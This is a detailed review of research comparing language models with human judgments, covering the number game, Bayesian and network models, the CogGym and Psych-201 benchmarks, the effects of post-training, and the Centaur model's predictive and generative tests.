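*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) combines a language model with a Bayesian model. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, reads the examples and proposes 50 to 100 rules in English, such as "a power of 2". It then translates each rule into a short Python program that checks which numbers from 1 to 100 fit the rule. The rest of the method works like Tenenbaum's model, with the proposed rules as the hypotheses.

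Ellis compared the predictions with the ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants. The fit was decent when the prior came from the probability a language model gave to each rule's wording, and very close when Ellis tuned the prior on the participants' ratings. With 100 proposed rules, the tuned version had an R² of 0.95 on ratings not used for tuning. The fit was much worse when the rules were written in Python instead of English, and also poor when Codex proposed rules without seeing the examples.

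The score of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it appears. The tuned version has about 400 adjustable parameters, but Tenenbaum's data contain only 240 average ratings, from eight sets. Ellis left out individual ratings instead of whole sets, so the tuning data included other ratings for the same examples, and the score does not show how well the method would predict answers to new sets.

Ellis also tested GPT-4 on the game directly, asking whether each target belonged to the same concept as the examples. Ellis measured the share of yes answers among ten samples and rescaled it to fit the human ratings as well as possible. Even after rescaling, GPT-4's judgments were "decidedly different from humans". Rescaling can correct a general tendency to say no, but it can't recover distinctions missing from the samples. If GPT-4 rejects both 17 and 87 in all ten samples after {16}, the two targets get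 the same rescaled rating, although people rated 17 higher. Ellis adds that GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong, since there is no fact about whether 30 belongs with 60.

### o1-mini on all 255 sets

In December 2025, Bazigaran and Sohn published a much broader comparison. They asked o1-mini about all 100 targets for each of Bigelow and Piantadosi's 255 sets, asking each question ten times. They measured how far o1-mini's and people's answers were from the Bayesian model's predictions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over sets. With the prior divided equally between mathematical rules and intervals (λ = 0.5), the divergence was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini. People's answers were also closer to the Bayesian model's predictions than to o1-mini's answers.

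Most of the gap came from sets with few examples. After four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. After a single example, it rarely accepted any other number. When that example was 10, 15 or 43, it accepted only the example itself, while people also accepted nearby and related numbers. People's distance from the Bayesian model hardly changed with the number of examples.

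o1-mini sometimes found a rule from only two examples. After {70, 15}, it accepted numbers that fit a common rule, as people did. After {10, 3}, however, its answers showed no gradual decline with distance, unlike people's answers and the Bayesian model's predictions.

Bazigaran and Sohn next fitted the Bayesian model to each set of answers. This reduced the divergence to 0.30 for people and 0.49 for o1-mini. The best value of λ was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, and a λ of 1 gives intervals no weight. The estimated noise was 0.15 for people and 0 for o1-mini.

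Three variants of the model were used to test which of its parts matter. The first drops the size principle. The second uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior, instead of averaging over all hypotheses. The third ignores the prior and uses the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which is the smallest one that fits the examples.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
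|---|---|---|
| Full model, λ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, fitted | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Highest posterior only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Highest likelihood only | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The maximum-likelihood variant is the worst match for people and the best for o1-mini. On sets with one example, it fits o1-mini much better than the full model does. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relies on maximum likelihood, which would explain why it fails to generalise from one example. They suggest that the model may not consider several hypotheses at once, possibly because of limited memory. But even this variant is further from o1-mini (0.42) than the unfitted full model is from people (0.36).

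### Whether o1-mini uses maximum likelihood

The evidence for this conclusion depends on the hypothesis list counting single numbers as intervals. When 43 is the only example, the smallest hypothesis that fits is "only 43", so the maximum-likelihood variant accepts 43 and rejects every other number. Any process that just repeats the example would give the same answers, whether or not it compares hypotheses.

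The fitted λ of 1 also conflicts with this explanation, because it gives no weight to intervals, including the one that contains only 43. In Tenenbaum's list, the mathematical hypotheses that contain 43 are odd numbers, primes and numbers ending in 3. All three also contain 53, so with λ = 1 the full model would give 53 a probability of 1. Yet o1-mini hardly accepted anything but 43. A λ of 1 therefore cannot describe what o1-mini does after one example, though it may describe its preference for rules after several.

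A cautious way of answering could produce the same pattern. In the interactive version of the Bayesian model described earlier, the probability after {16} is 0.15 for 17 and 0.09 for 10. A respondent with these beliefs who says yes only above 0.5 would reject both numbers every time. Human averages can still show a gradient because people differ in their expectations and in how sure they need to be before saying yes, whereas the ten runs of o1-mini all come from one system. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from other language models were also sharply peaked, and one would expect such answers to give an estimated noise of 0.

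Pooling also limits what the data show about individuals. The variant that uses only the most probable hypothesis fits the human data badly, but this does not show that each person averages over many hypotheses. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, suppose each person who sees {16} picks one hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior and answers according to it. Then 24% of people would accept 10, the same figure that averaging predicts.

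The wording of the question could also matter, but it is unlikely to explain every mismatch. Bazigaran and Sohn describe the task as judging whether a number belongs to the same concept, which is less open to an overly literal reading than asking what is likely to come next. Ellis's question to GPT-4 was also about belonging, and GPT-4's answers still differed from people's, although this evidence comes from a different model.

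A researcher could test these explanations by telling o1-mini that the program accepts at least five numbers and asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. The hypothesis "only 43" would then be impossible. The smallest remaining hypotheses would be intervals of five numbers, so a maximum-likelihood reasoner would give no probability to anything outside the range 39 to 47. A model that weighs several hypotheses would also give some probability to 13 and 73, which also end in 3.

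Maximum likelihood describes at most o1-mini, not language models in general, because DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B all showed less systematic patterns. Bazigaran and Sohn report that DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to generalise beyond the examples, while GPT-4o-mini generalised only partly. Llama 3 8B often accepted nearly every number at temperature 0, which is the opposite of choosing the smallest hypothesis.

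That model, o1-mini, is also old. OpenAI released it in 2024, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of more recent models. Wu and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally match people better across many experiments, although progress is slow. Newer models may therefore generalise more readily from one example without matching people closely. In the {15, 39, 35} item discussed earlier, three recent models accepted 41 in every run, while most people rejected it. This fits a strong preference for rules, but one item with three examples is weak evidence of how these models respond to a single example.

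### People and the size principle

Removing the size principle brought the Bayesian model slightly closer to people, from 0.36 to 0.33. Tenenbaum had found the opposite with his eight sets. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the difference may well be real.

One possible explanation is that many people do not treat the examples as random picks from the numbers that fit the rule, which would make their assumptions closer to weak sampling. Another is that the size principle makes the model's predictions too extreme for averaged human data. Inattention and differences between people keep average answers away from 0 and 1, so a model with less extreme predictions can fit better even if most people follow the principle.

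The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Bazigaran and Sohn kept the variants' parameters fixed. The full model reached 0.30 once they adjusted its noise and rule bias, and the variant without the size principle might also improve if its parameters were adjusted. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) developed a more direct test of the principle and found support for it across diverse datasets.

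### A network that starts from the Bayesian model

A Bayesian model may fit human data imperfectly because its assumptions are too rigid. In August 2026, Lake and colleagues proposed a way to relax them, called Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning (BBT). It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. This transformer is small, with about 30 million parameters, and was not trained on ordinary text.

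In the first of two training stages, a program repeatedly picks a hypothesis from Tenenbaum's prior, draws a few examples from it and labels other numbers by whether they belong to it. The network learns to predict these labels from 100,000 such synthetic tasks. The best predictions for these tasks are the Bayesian ones, so the network can learn them without anyone calculating a posterior. After this stage, the network's predictions for new sets correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

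In the second stage, Lake and colleagues trained the network further on people's answers to 178 of the 255 sets. They used another 26 sets to choose which version of the network to keep, and tested that version on the remaining 51. For comparison, they trained one network only on the synthetic tasks and another only on human answers.

They also tuned the Bayesian model itself. In one version, they adjusted only the prior of each hypothesis. In another, with 518,569 adjustable parameters, they also adjusted the likelihoods, so the hypothesis "even numbers" could favour some even numbers over others, or give some probability to odd ones.

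The table shows how well each version predicted the answers to the 51 test sets. Lake and colleagues report log-likelihoods, which are the negatives of the NLL values below.

| Version | Total NLL | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 31,332.6 | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model, tuned prior | 31,419.3 | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model, tuned prior and likelihoods | 28,736.7 | 0.78 | 0.166 |
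| Network, synthetic tasks only | 31,435.7 | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network, human answers only | 31,465.2 | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network, both stages (BBT) | 28,157.9 | 0.81 | 0.153 |

BBT has the best result on all three scores. Its NLL is 3,175 lower than the original Bayesian model's, but this total covers tens of thousands of answers. If the 51 sets have a proportional share of the 272,700 answers, the typical probability BBT assigned to a person's actual answer was about 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the Bayesian model and 0.50 for a coin flip.

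The Bayesian model with tuned likelihoods achieved more than four-fifths of BBT's reduction in NLL without a neural network. However, this was possible only because the number game has a manageable list of hypotheses. In many other tasks, the list is too long to calculate the Bayesian predictions exactly.

Lake and colleagues split the data by set, and each Mechanical Turk worker had judged 15 sets, so the same people may have contributed to both the training and test data. Many sets also come from the same underlying concepts. The results show that BBT can predict answers to new sets, but not how well it would predict a new group of people or unfamiliar kinds of rule.

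### Why the scores disagree

The network trained only on human answers has a lower error than the original Bayesian model, but also a lower correlation. The Bayesian model orders the targets more accurately by how often people accept them, but its probabilities are further from the actual acceptance rates.

The published scores are enough to show how much of its error is a matter of scale. If the human proportions have a standard deviation of s, any model with a correlation of r has an RMSE of at least

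s × √(1 − r²)

For BBT, r is 0.81 and the RMSE is 0.153, so s can be at most 0.153 / 0.586, or about 0.26. Predicting the average human proportion for every target would give an RMSE equal to s. The original Bayesian model therefore has a larger error than this constant guess, even though its predictions contain far more information about which numbers people accept.

Multiplying the Bayesian probabilities by a suitable constant and adding another would reduce the RMSE to about 0.20 or less without changing the correlation. The Bayesian model would then do better on both measures than the network trained only on human answers. It already has a slightly better NLL, partly because Lake and colleagues fitted a lapse rate for every version, which reduces the penalty for extreme predictions.

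### The best error and the sampling noise

BBT's RMSE of 0.153 includes the noise in the human proportions. The data from Bigelow and Piantadosi average 10.7 answers per combination of set and target. If every target had a true acceptance rate of 50%, the noise formula from the previous section would give a typical error of 0.153, the same as the RMSE. The actual noise must be lower, because people clearly accept some targets much more often than others.

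Taking s to be 0.26 gives a rough estimate. If people accept between 20% and 40% of the targets overall, the typical noise is between 0.10 and 0.13. Subtracting its square from the square of BBT's RMSE and taking the square root leaves an error of about 0.08 to 0.12 for the network itself. Under the same assumptions, the highest possible correlation is between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with BBT's 0.81. The network is fairly close to the limit of these data, but a better model could still explain more of people's answers.

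These studies do not show where o1-mini would fall in the table. Bazigaran and Sohn report divergences averaged over all 255 sets, while Lake and colleagues report different scores for 51 of those sets and did not test a general-purpose language model.

### What the tuning revealed

To find out what BBT had learned, Lake and colleagues looked for a small weighted mixture of Tenenbaum's hypotheses that would reproduce BBT's predictions for a given set of numbers. For {66, 78}, the original Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6", while the mixture for BBT gives "even numbers" a weight of 0.46 and also includes "multiples of 6" and "ends in 6".

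The appearance of "ends in 6" is surprising because the example 78 does not end in 6. In the original model, a hypothesis that excludes an example has a likelihood of zero, so its posterior probability is zero whatever its prior. This may be why tuning the prior alone helped so little, while tuning the likelihoods helped a great deal. People may judge some targets by their resemblance to a single example, so that 46 seems to belong because it looks like 66. Some participants may also have overlooked 78.

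The answers to {8, 80, 48} show a similar effect. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior of 0.89, but its weight in the mixture for BBT is only 0.26, followed by 0.24 for "ends in 8" and 0.17 for "even numbers". Again, one example, 80, does not fit "ends in 8". BBT still failed to predict that people would accept all the numbers in the 80s.

Lake and colleagues found the same shift when they analysed the network's predictions for 1,600 synthetic sets. After tuning on human answers, "even", "odd" and "ends in" a certain digit had much more influence, while intervals and powers lost the most. People seem to favour simple properties they can see at a glance, even where a narrower rule would explain the examples better.

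This analysis identifies mathematical rules more reliably than intervals. When tested on the network trained only on synthetic tasks, it recovered the correct rule for 97.1% of the sets but the exact interval for only 1.9%, because neighbouring intervals lead to nearly identical predictions. The analysis can also describe the network only in terms of Tenenbaum's original hypotheses, so if BBT had learned a rule such as "contains the digit 8", the analysis would have represented it as a mixture of other rules.

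## Benchmarks that pool hundreds of experiments

A model that answers the number game differently from people may still resemble them on other tasks. Two projects from 2026 compare models with people across hundreds of experiments. CogGym, which Ying and colleagues published in September, measures how closely a model's average answers follow those of a group of people. Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues published in May, measures how well a model predicts individual participants' answers.

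### The construction of CogGym

CogGym contains 258 experiments from 100 papers, with contributions from more than 30 research labs. Of the experiments, 91 use text, 82 images and 85 video. They test common-sense reasoning, such as judging what another person knows, how much someone is to blame, or which object is under a cloth. Many of the questions have no correct answer.

A single specification of each experiment produces both the web page for people and the prompt for models. AI agents checked the specifications against the original papers and materials on ten points, including the order of trials and the meaning of the response scale. The CogGym team then did its own audit.

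Ying and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, and had each model answer every question ten times. For each experiment, they calculated the squared correlation (R²) between the model's average answers and people's, then averaged R² over experiments. All the models with video scores come from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen families.

| Average R² | Text | Images | Video |
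|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | – |
| Qwen3.5 Flash 35B | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average R² in all three formats but was well below the human reference, which is the R² expected from another sample of people.

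The video result is the least certain. Ying and colleagues could estimate the human reference only for experiments with enough individual answers. On the 62 video experiments that qualified, Gemini averaged 0.23, compared with 0.43 overall. If Gemini had scores for all 85 video experiments, it would have had to average about 0.97 on the other 23, which is implausibly high. Some scores are probably missing, so the two averages may cover quite different selections of experiments.

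Video also looks difficult when models estimate how people's answers would be distributed. On text, the best model's average distance from the human distribution was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between two groups of people and 0.28 for treating all answers as equally likely. On video, the best model's distance was 0.25, barely better than the 0.29 for treating all answers as equally likely, and several models did worse than 0.29.

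### Model size and progress over time

Larger models generally match people better. Among open-weight models, the correlation between size and R² was 0.81 for text and video and about 0.75 for images. In the Qwen3.5 family, R² on text rose from 0.12 for a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to 0.35 with 9 billion and 0.49 with 35 billion.

Larger models also tend to be newer, so Ying and colleagues estimated the effects of size and release date together. Among models of the same size, newer ones did not match the human data significantly better on text or images, but they did slightly better on video. This analysis covers only open-weight models, because companies rarely disclose the size of closed ones.

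In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) found that base models also predict people's answers better when they are larger, based on 18 experiments from Psych-201. Making a model ten times larger reduced its negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 0.118 for Qwen3 and 0.204 for Llama 3, which means the typical probability the model gave to the answer a person chose rose by about 13% and 23%, respectively.

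They then trained the models on human answers from Psych-101, an older collection of experiments. Afterwards, a tenfold increase in model size made almost no difference for new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, reducing NLL by 0.014 for Qwen3 and 0.026 for Llama 3. On the 18 experiments from Psych-201, which were new to the models, the same increase still reduced NLL by 0.104 and 0.172. Training on human data can therefore make up for a model's small size on familiar tasks, but much less on unfamiliar ones.

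Progress on CogGym has been slower than on tests of science, mathematics and coding, where the best models now score close to the maximum. On CogGym's text experiments, GPT-4o from 2024 has an R² of 0.52 and the much newer GPT-5.2 has 0.51. On images, GPT-5.2 does better, with 0.47 compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o. The rates of improvement are hard to compare exactly because the other tests report the percentage of correct answers, while CogGym reports a squared correlation.

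Ying and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and reward the model for getting it right, but there is no such check for how much blame someone deserves. Still, the two kinds of ability are related. *SimBench* is a benchmark in which models predict how groups of people answered surveys and other questions. Hu and colleagues found that eight models' SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.48 with competition mathematics.

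Average scores also depend on how researchers build the benchmark. According to a project page about an earlier version of CogGym, most of the 35 models tested had an R² between 0.23 and 0.33 on 320 experiments, and progress had "largely stagnated". The September paper reports higher scores and clear improvement with model size, but it uses a different selection of experiments and models. The human reference rose from 0.85 to between 0.92 and 0.95, which may be mostly due to a change in calculation. The September paper uses the Spearman–Brown correction, which would raise an uncorrected 0.85 to 0.92.

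CogGym's published scores cover models only up to April 2026, so they do not show whether the leading models released since then match people any better.

### Differences between experiments

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. But an experiment's topic is a poor predictor of how closely a model will match people. The same model can match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly better than chance in another on the same topic. Ying and colleagues found large differences even between experiments from the same paper.

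Different models often score poorly on the same experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from different companies, but their scores are correlated across experiments. When one leading model scores poorly on an experiment, switching to another is therefore unlikely to help much. The cause could lie in the experiments or in something the models share, such as similar training. Ying and colleagues checked whether memorised studies, unreliable human data or superhuman accuracy explained the low scores, and found that none of them did.

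### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

Psych-201 began with a call on social media. Researchers responded by converting their data into transcripts, each containing one participant's complete session. Binz and colleagues then checked the submissions for obvious errors. The collection has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. It includes experiments on learning from rewards, risky choices, language, memory and economic games, as well as studies of children and comparisons between countries.

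Binz and colleagues set aside 10% of the participants in each dataset, up to 100 people, for testing. At each response, a model receives the transcript up to that point and is scored by the NLL of what the participant did next. The base model Qwen2.5-72B did best, with an average NLL of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.21 for a person's response. This is not comparable with the figures of 0.5 to 0.6 for the number game, because some Psych-201 tasks allow far more than two answers.

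Binz and colleagues measured the effect of post-training by comparing each post-trained model with its own base model. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The base models did better, by an average d of 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models with added vision.

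These effects are small, as even a d of 0.2 counts as small by a common convention. If both models' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the base model beats one from the instruction-tuned model about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But base models did better in almost every comparison, with the largest gaps in reasoning and language experiments.

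The average gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved from one generation to the next, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer instruction-tuned models match people less well than older ones. They may have improved too, but more slowly.

Many researchers try to make a model's answers more human-like by adding a *persona*, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. The effect on the score was between d = −0.02 and d = 0.02. The interview didn't help even in studies of children and adolescents, where age is known to affect behaviour.

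However, the transcripts already contain the participant's earlier choices, which may predict the next one better than age or education does. The result therefore shows that personal details add little to a record of someone's behaviour, but not how useful they are when no such record exists, as in most simulated surveys. Hu and colleagues tested models without such records, using questions on which groups differ strongly. The models predicted the answers of specific groups less accurately than those of the whole population, especially for groups defined by how religious they are.

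### Whether the models are merely too certain

A simple explanation for the gap is that post-training makes models more deterministic. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A base model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average NLL of 0.67. A post-trained model that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has an average NLL of 1.23, although it also gives A the higher probability.

Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring accuracy, or how often people chose the model's most probable option. In the example, both models have an accuracy of 60%, because exaggerating a preference does not change which option comes first. If post-training only increased certainty, accuracy would stay the same. But on a set of experiments with a fixed list of options, the post-trained models were consistently less accurate than their base models, so post-training must also change which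 option is most probable.

Greater certainty may still account for part of the gap, but the accuracy test does not measure how much. A researcher could find out by rescaling each model's probabilities with a temperature fitted on separate data and comparing the NLLs again, since any remaining gap would have another cause.

Instruction-tuned models did even worse when Binz and colleagues used the format designed for them, so the plain text used in the main results probably does not explain why they did worse there. Companies train these models on a particular arrangement of user and assistant turns. The reasoning models had to predict each response immediately, so their scores do not show how well they would predict people after writing out their reasoning.

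### Cases where post-training helps

Post-training does not make predictions worse in every task, but it usually did in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in such games. They correlated the probabilities each model gave to the possible decisions with what people did. The correlation was higher for the base model in 213 comparisons and for the post-trained model in 22.

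In one-round games, the post-trained model won 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries it won 62 to 28. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. This can help in one-round games because people's choices are fairly close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Over several rounds, people also retaliate, return favours and respond to their opponent's reputation.

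The type of data could have caused the reversal, because the one-round games and lotteries were scored against response proportions and the longer games against individual decisions. But the same pattern appeared within the longer games, where all the scores used individual decisions. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

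Psych-201 may therefore show a penalty for post-training partly because its transcripts include each participant's history. CogGym presents each trial separately, so the penalty could be smaller there or even reversed, but its results can't be used to check this because it includes no ordinary base models.

On SimBench, Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning helped most on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer and hurt on the most divided ones. For questions with two options, the effect became negative when the split was closer than roughly 76% to 24%. They estimated that instruction tuning directly raised scores by 6.46 points, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, but lowered them by 1.74 points by making the distributions less spread out.

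In SimBench, Hu and colleagues took base models' answers from next-token probabilities but asked instruction-tuned models to write out a distribution, so part of the difference between the two may come from how the answers were obtained. A base model that gives every option a similar probability will also do well on questions where people are divided, even if it has no information about why they disagree.

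### Why the two benchmarks have no common ranking

CogGym and Psych-201 differ at almost every step of the comparison:

| | CogGym | Psych-201 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One trial | A participant's session so far |
| Human data | Average answers of a group | Each person's answers |
| Main readout | Ten written answers | Next-token probabilities |
| Main score | R² | NLL |
| Models | Open and closed, nearly all post-trained | Open, both base and post-trained |
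| Tasks | Common-sense reasoning with text, images and video | Mainly learning, decisions and language, as text |
| Comparison point | Agreement between people | The model's own base version |

These differences can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that after seeing {16} in the number game, half of the participants follow "even numbers" and half follow "powers of two". Everyone accepts 64, nobody accepts 17, and half accept 10. Model A always predicts these proportions, regardless of a participant's earlier answers. Model B favors "powers of two" when given a question on its own, but can infer a participant's rule from earlier answers.

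With CogGym's scoring, model A has an R² of 1 on these three targets, while model B has 0.67 because it always rejects 10. On Psych-201, model B could use the fact that a participant accepted 20 to give "yes" a probability of 0.95 for 10. Its NLL for a yes would be 0.05, compared with 0.69 for model A. Model A is better than model B at predicting the group but worse at predicting individuals.

NLL also penalises overconfidence much more heavily than R² does. Psych-201 has no published human reference like CogGym's and, as Oh and Gobet note, no published scores from specialised cognitive models. Psych-201 can show that one model predicts people better than another, but not how close either is to the best possible prediction.

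### What one average can show

An average over many experiments is useful for finding general patterns, such as the benefit of larger models, because no single unusual task can determine the result. It is much less useful for predicting how a model will do on a particular experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average R² on text is 0.59, but in five text experiments that Ying and colleagues repeated with new participants, its R² ranged from 0.39 to 0.95. An average of 0.59 also doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are human-like, or that it reasons like a person 59% of the time.

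A model's average score reflects only the experiments in the benchmark, which are not a random sample of human thinking. CogGym's experiments come from labs that build computational models, while Psych-201's come from researchers who answered a public call. Adding more video experiments to CogGym would lower a model's average even if the model did not change.

Small differences between models are also unreliable. Grok 4.3 has an R² of 0.52 on the full set of text experiments, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 80 experiments with enough individual human answers, Grok scores 0.60 and Gemini 0.59. The standard errors of about 0.03 on the full set are not enough to tell which of two models is better, because both models answered the same experiments. A fairer test would calculate the difference between the models in each experiment and average those differences.

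Finally, a model's score depends on the set-up in which it is tested. In both benchmarks, a model's own choices never affect what happens next, because CogGym leaves out tasks in which they would and Psych-201 supplies the choices a person made. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) turned 25 psychology tasks into interactive versions and varied how much of its own history a model could use. For each task, they trained a small neural network on human data and used it to estimate how likely a person would be to make the language model's choices. How well the model matched people depended on both the task and the form of memory. Memory improved the score mainly by making the model's choices more predictable rather than more human-like.

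## Centaur and the dispute over shortcuts

Researchers can also train a language model directly on human answers. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known example, Centaur, as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in text. Critics accept that Centaur's predictions are accurate, but dispute what information it uses to make them and whether it behaves like a person when it continues from its own earlier choices instead of a person's.

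### Training on Psych-101

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by taking Llama 3.1, Meta's base model with 70 billion parameters, and training it further on transcripts from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 covers 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and the participants come mainly from rich Western countries.

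During training, Centaur was scored only on how well it predicted the human responses. In a line such as "You press C and get 3 points", its error depended only on the probability it gave to "C". It could still use the instructions and points to predict the next response.

The original parameters stayed fixed. Binz and colleagues added small *adapters* to the layers of the network and trained only those. A layer normally multiplies its input, X, by a large matrix, W. With an adapter, the output becomes

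Y = XW + α × XL₁L₂

where α sets the strength of the adapter, L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million numbers and the two adapter matrices contain 128,000. The number eight is the adapter's *rank*, and a higher rank lets training change the model more. In total, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

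### Accuracy on new participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama and with 14 models from psychology and statistics, each designed for a particular kind of task. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the mean NLL per response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised model |
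|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the response a new participant gave, compared with 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialised models. It predicted responses better than the specialised model in all but one experiment.

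The test with a new cover story used the two-step task. In the version that Centaur was trained on, participants choose a spaceship, which usually flies to the same planet, and then look for treasure there. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The test with three options used a *bandit task*, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown payouts. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so this test differed fairly little from the training data. The logical reasoning test differed most, and there the typical probability rose only from 0.15 with Llama to 0.19 with Centaur.

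The specialised models were at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit these models to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants in the training data because they wanted to predict the behaviour of new people. Centaur, by contrast, can infer a new participant's habits from the earlier part of the transcript. In the test with three options, the specialised model also had to use parameters fitted to a task with two options, which may be why its NLL was close to 1.10, the value for random guessing.

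Centaur's performance can depend heavily on seeing a participant's earlier choices. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between sooner and later payments, Centaur did better than the estimated noise ceiling. It could do so because the ceiling is calculated as if each response were independent, while Centaur used the participant's other responses. When Binz and colleagues had it predict each response without the others, it reached only about half the ceiling, about the same as the specialised models.

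Centaur's internal states also predicted brain activity during the two-step task better than Llama's did, although its training data included no brain recordings. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex. Participants responded with their right hand, so Binz and colleagues suggest that this accuracy may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts participants' choices.

### Predictive and generative tests

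The results in the table come from *predictive tests*, in which the model receives a person's real choices up to each trial and predicts the next one. In a *generative test*, the model makes a choice, receives the payout for it, and continues from there. A model can do well on predictive tests and badly on generative ones.

Suppose a person plays two slot machines and repeats the previous choice on 90% of trials. A rule that always gives the previous choice a probability of 0.9 has a mean NLL of

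−[0.9 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1)] = 0.33

compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Its most probable option is correct 90% of the time, even though the rule ignores the payouts. When the person switches machines, the rule is wrong once. On the next trial it has the person's new choice to copy, so it is usually right again.

When the rule runs on its own choices, it has no human choices to copy. It still switches on one trial in ten, regardless of which machine pays more. If many runs of the rule start on machine 1, the share still choosing it after n more trials is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.55 after ten trials and then stays close to one half. If the machines swap payouts halfway through, most people gradually move to the better one, but the rule's behavior doesn't change.

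Generative tests are harder to score because the model's choices soon lead to payouts that differ from any participant's, so the two sequences can't be compared trial by trial. Researchers instead compare summary statistics, such as average reward, and the result can depend on which statistic they choose.

### Centaur's behaviour on its own

One of the three generative tests Binz and colleagues ran was the horizon task, which varies how many choices between two options a person has left. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. Centaur and people also gave similar weight to trying the less familiar option.

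The researchers also compared strategies in the two-step task. If a spaceship takes an unusual route to a planet where the player finds treasure, a simple learner chooses the same ship again. A player who considers the usual routes chooses the other ship, since it is more likely to reach that planet. Some simulated players followed the first strategy, some the second and some a mixture, as people do. In the third test, Centaur had to predict the moves of other players in economic games. It was right 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones, and people had shown a similar difference.

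Namazova and colleagues obtained much less favourable results. In their reversal learning task, one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the reference choices better than Llama did, but when it made the choices itself, it adapted less to the swap than Llama. In some runs Centaur chose the same option throughout, and in others it seemed to switch at random.

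The reference choices in this test came from a standard learning model, not from people. That model keeps an estimated value, V, for each option and updates it after each payout, r:

V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V)

The test therefore directly shows only that Centaur differs from this model. Even so, the runs that never adapted simulate people poorly, since earlier research found that people change their choices within several trials of a swap.

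Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on human data from the horizon task, on which it had been trained. It predicted choices about as well as a specialised model, although the test set had only six participants. When Centaur simulated the task on its own, its choices did not change as people's do when more trials are left, and did not improve over the trials as people's did. The two teams used different statistics for this task, so their results may not contradict each other. A simulation can have a human-like average reward and amount of exploration without adjusting its exploration to the number of trials left.

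The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and also behaved more like people. Centaur more often kept using a rule after it had changed, and more often abandoned a correct one.

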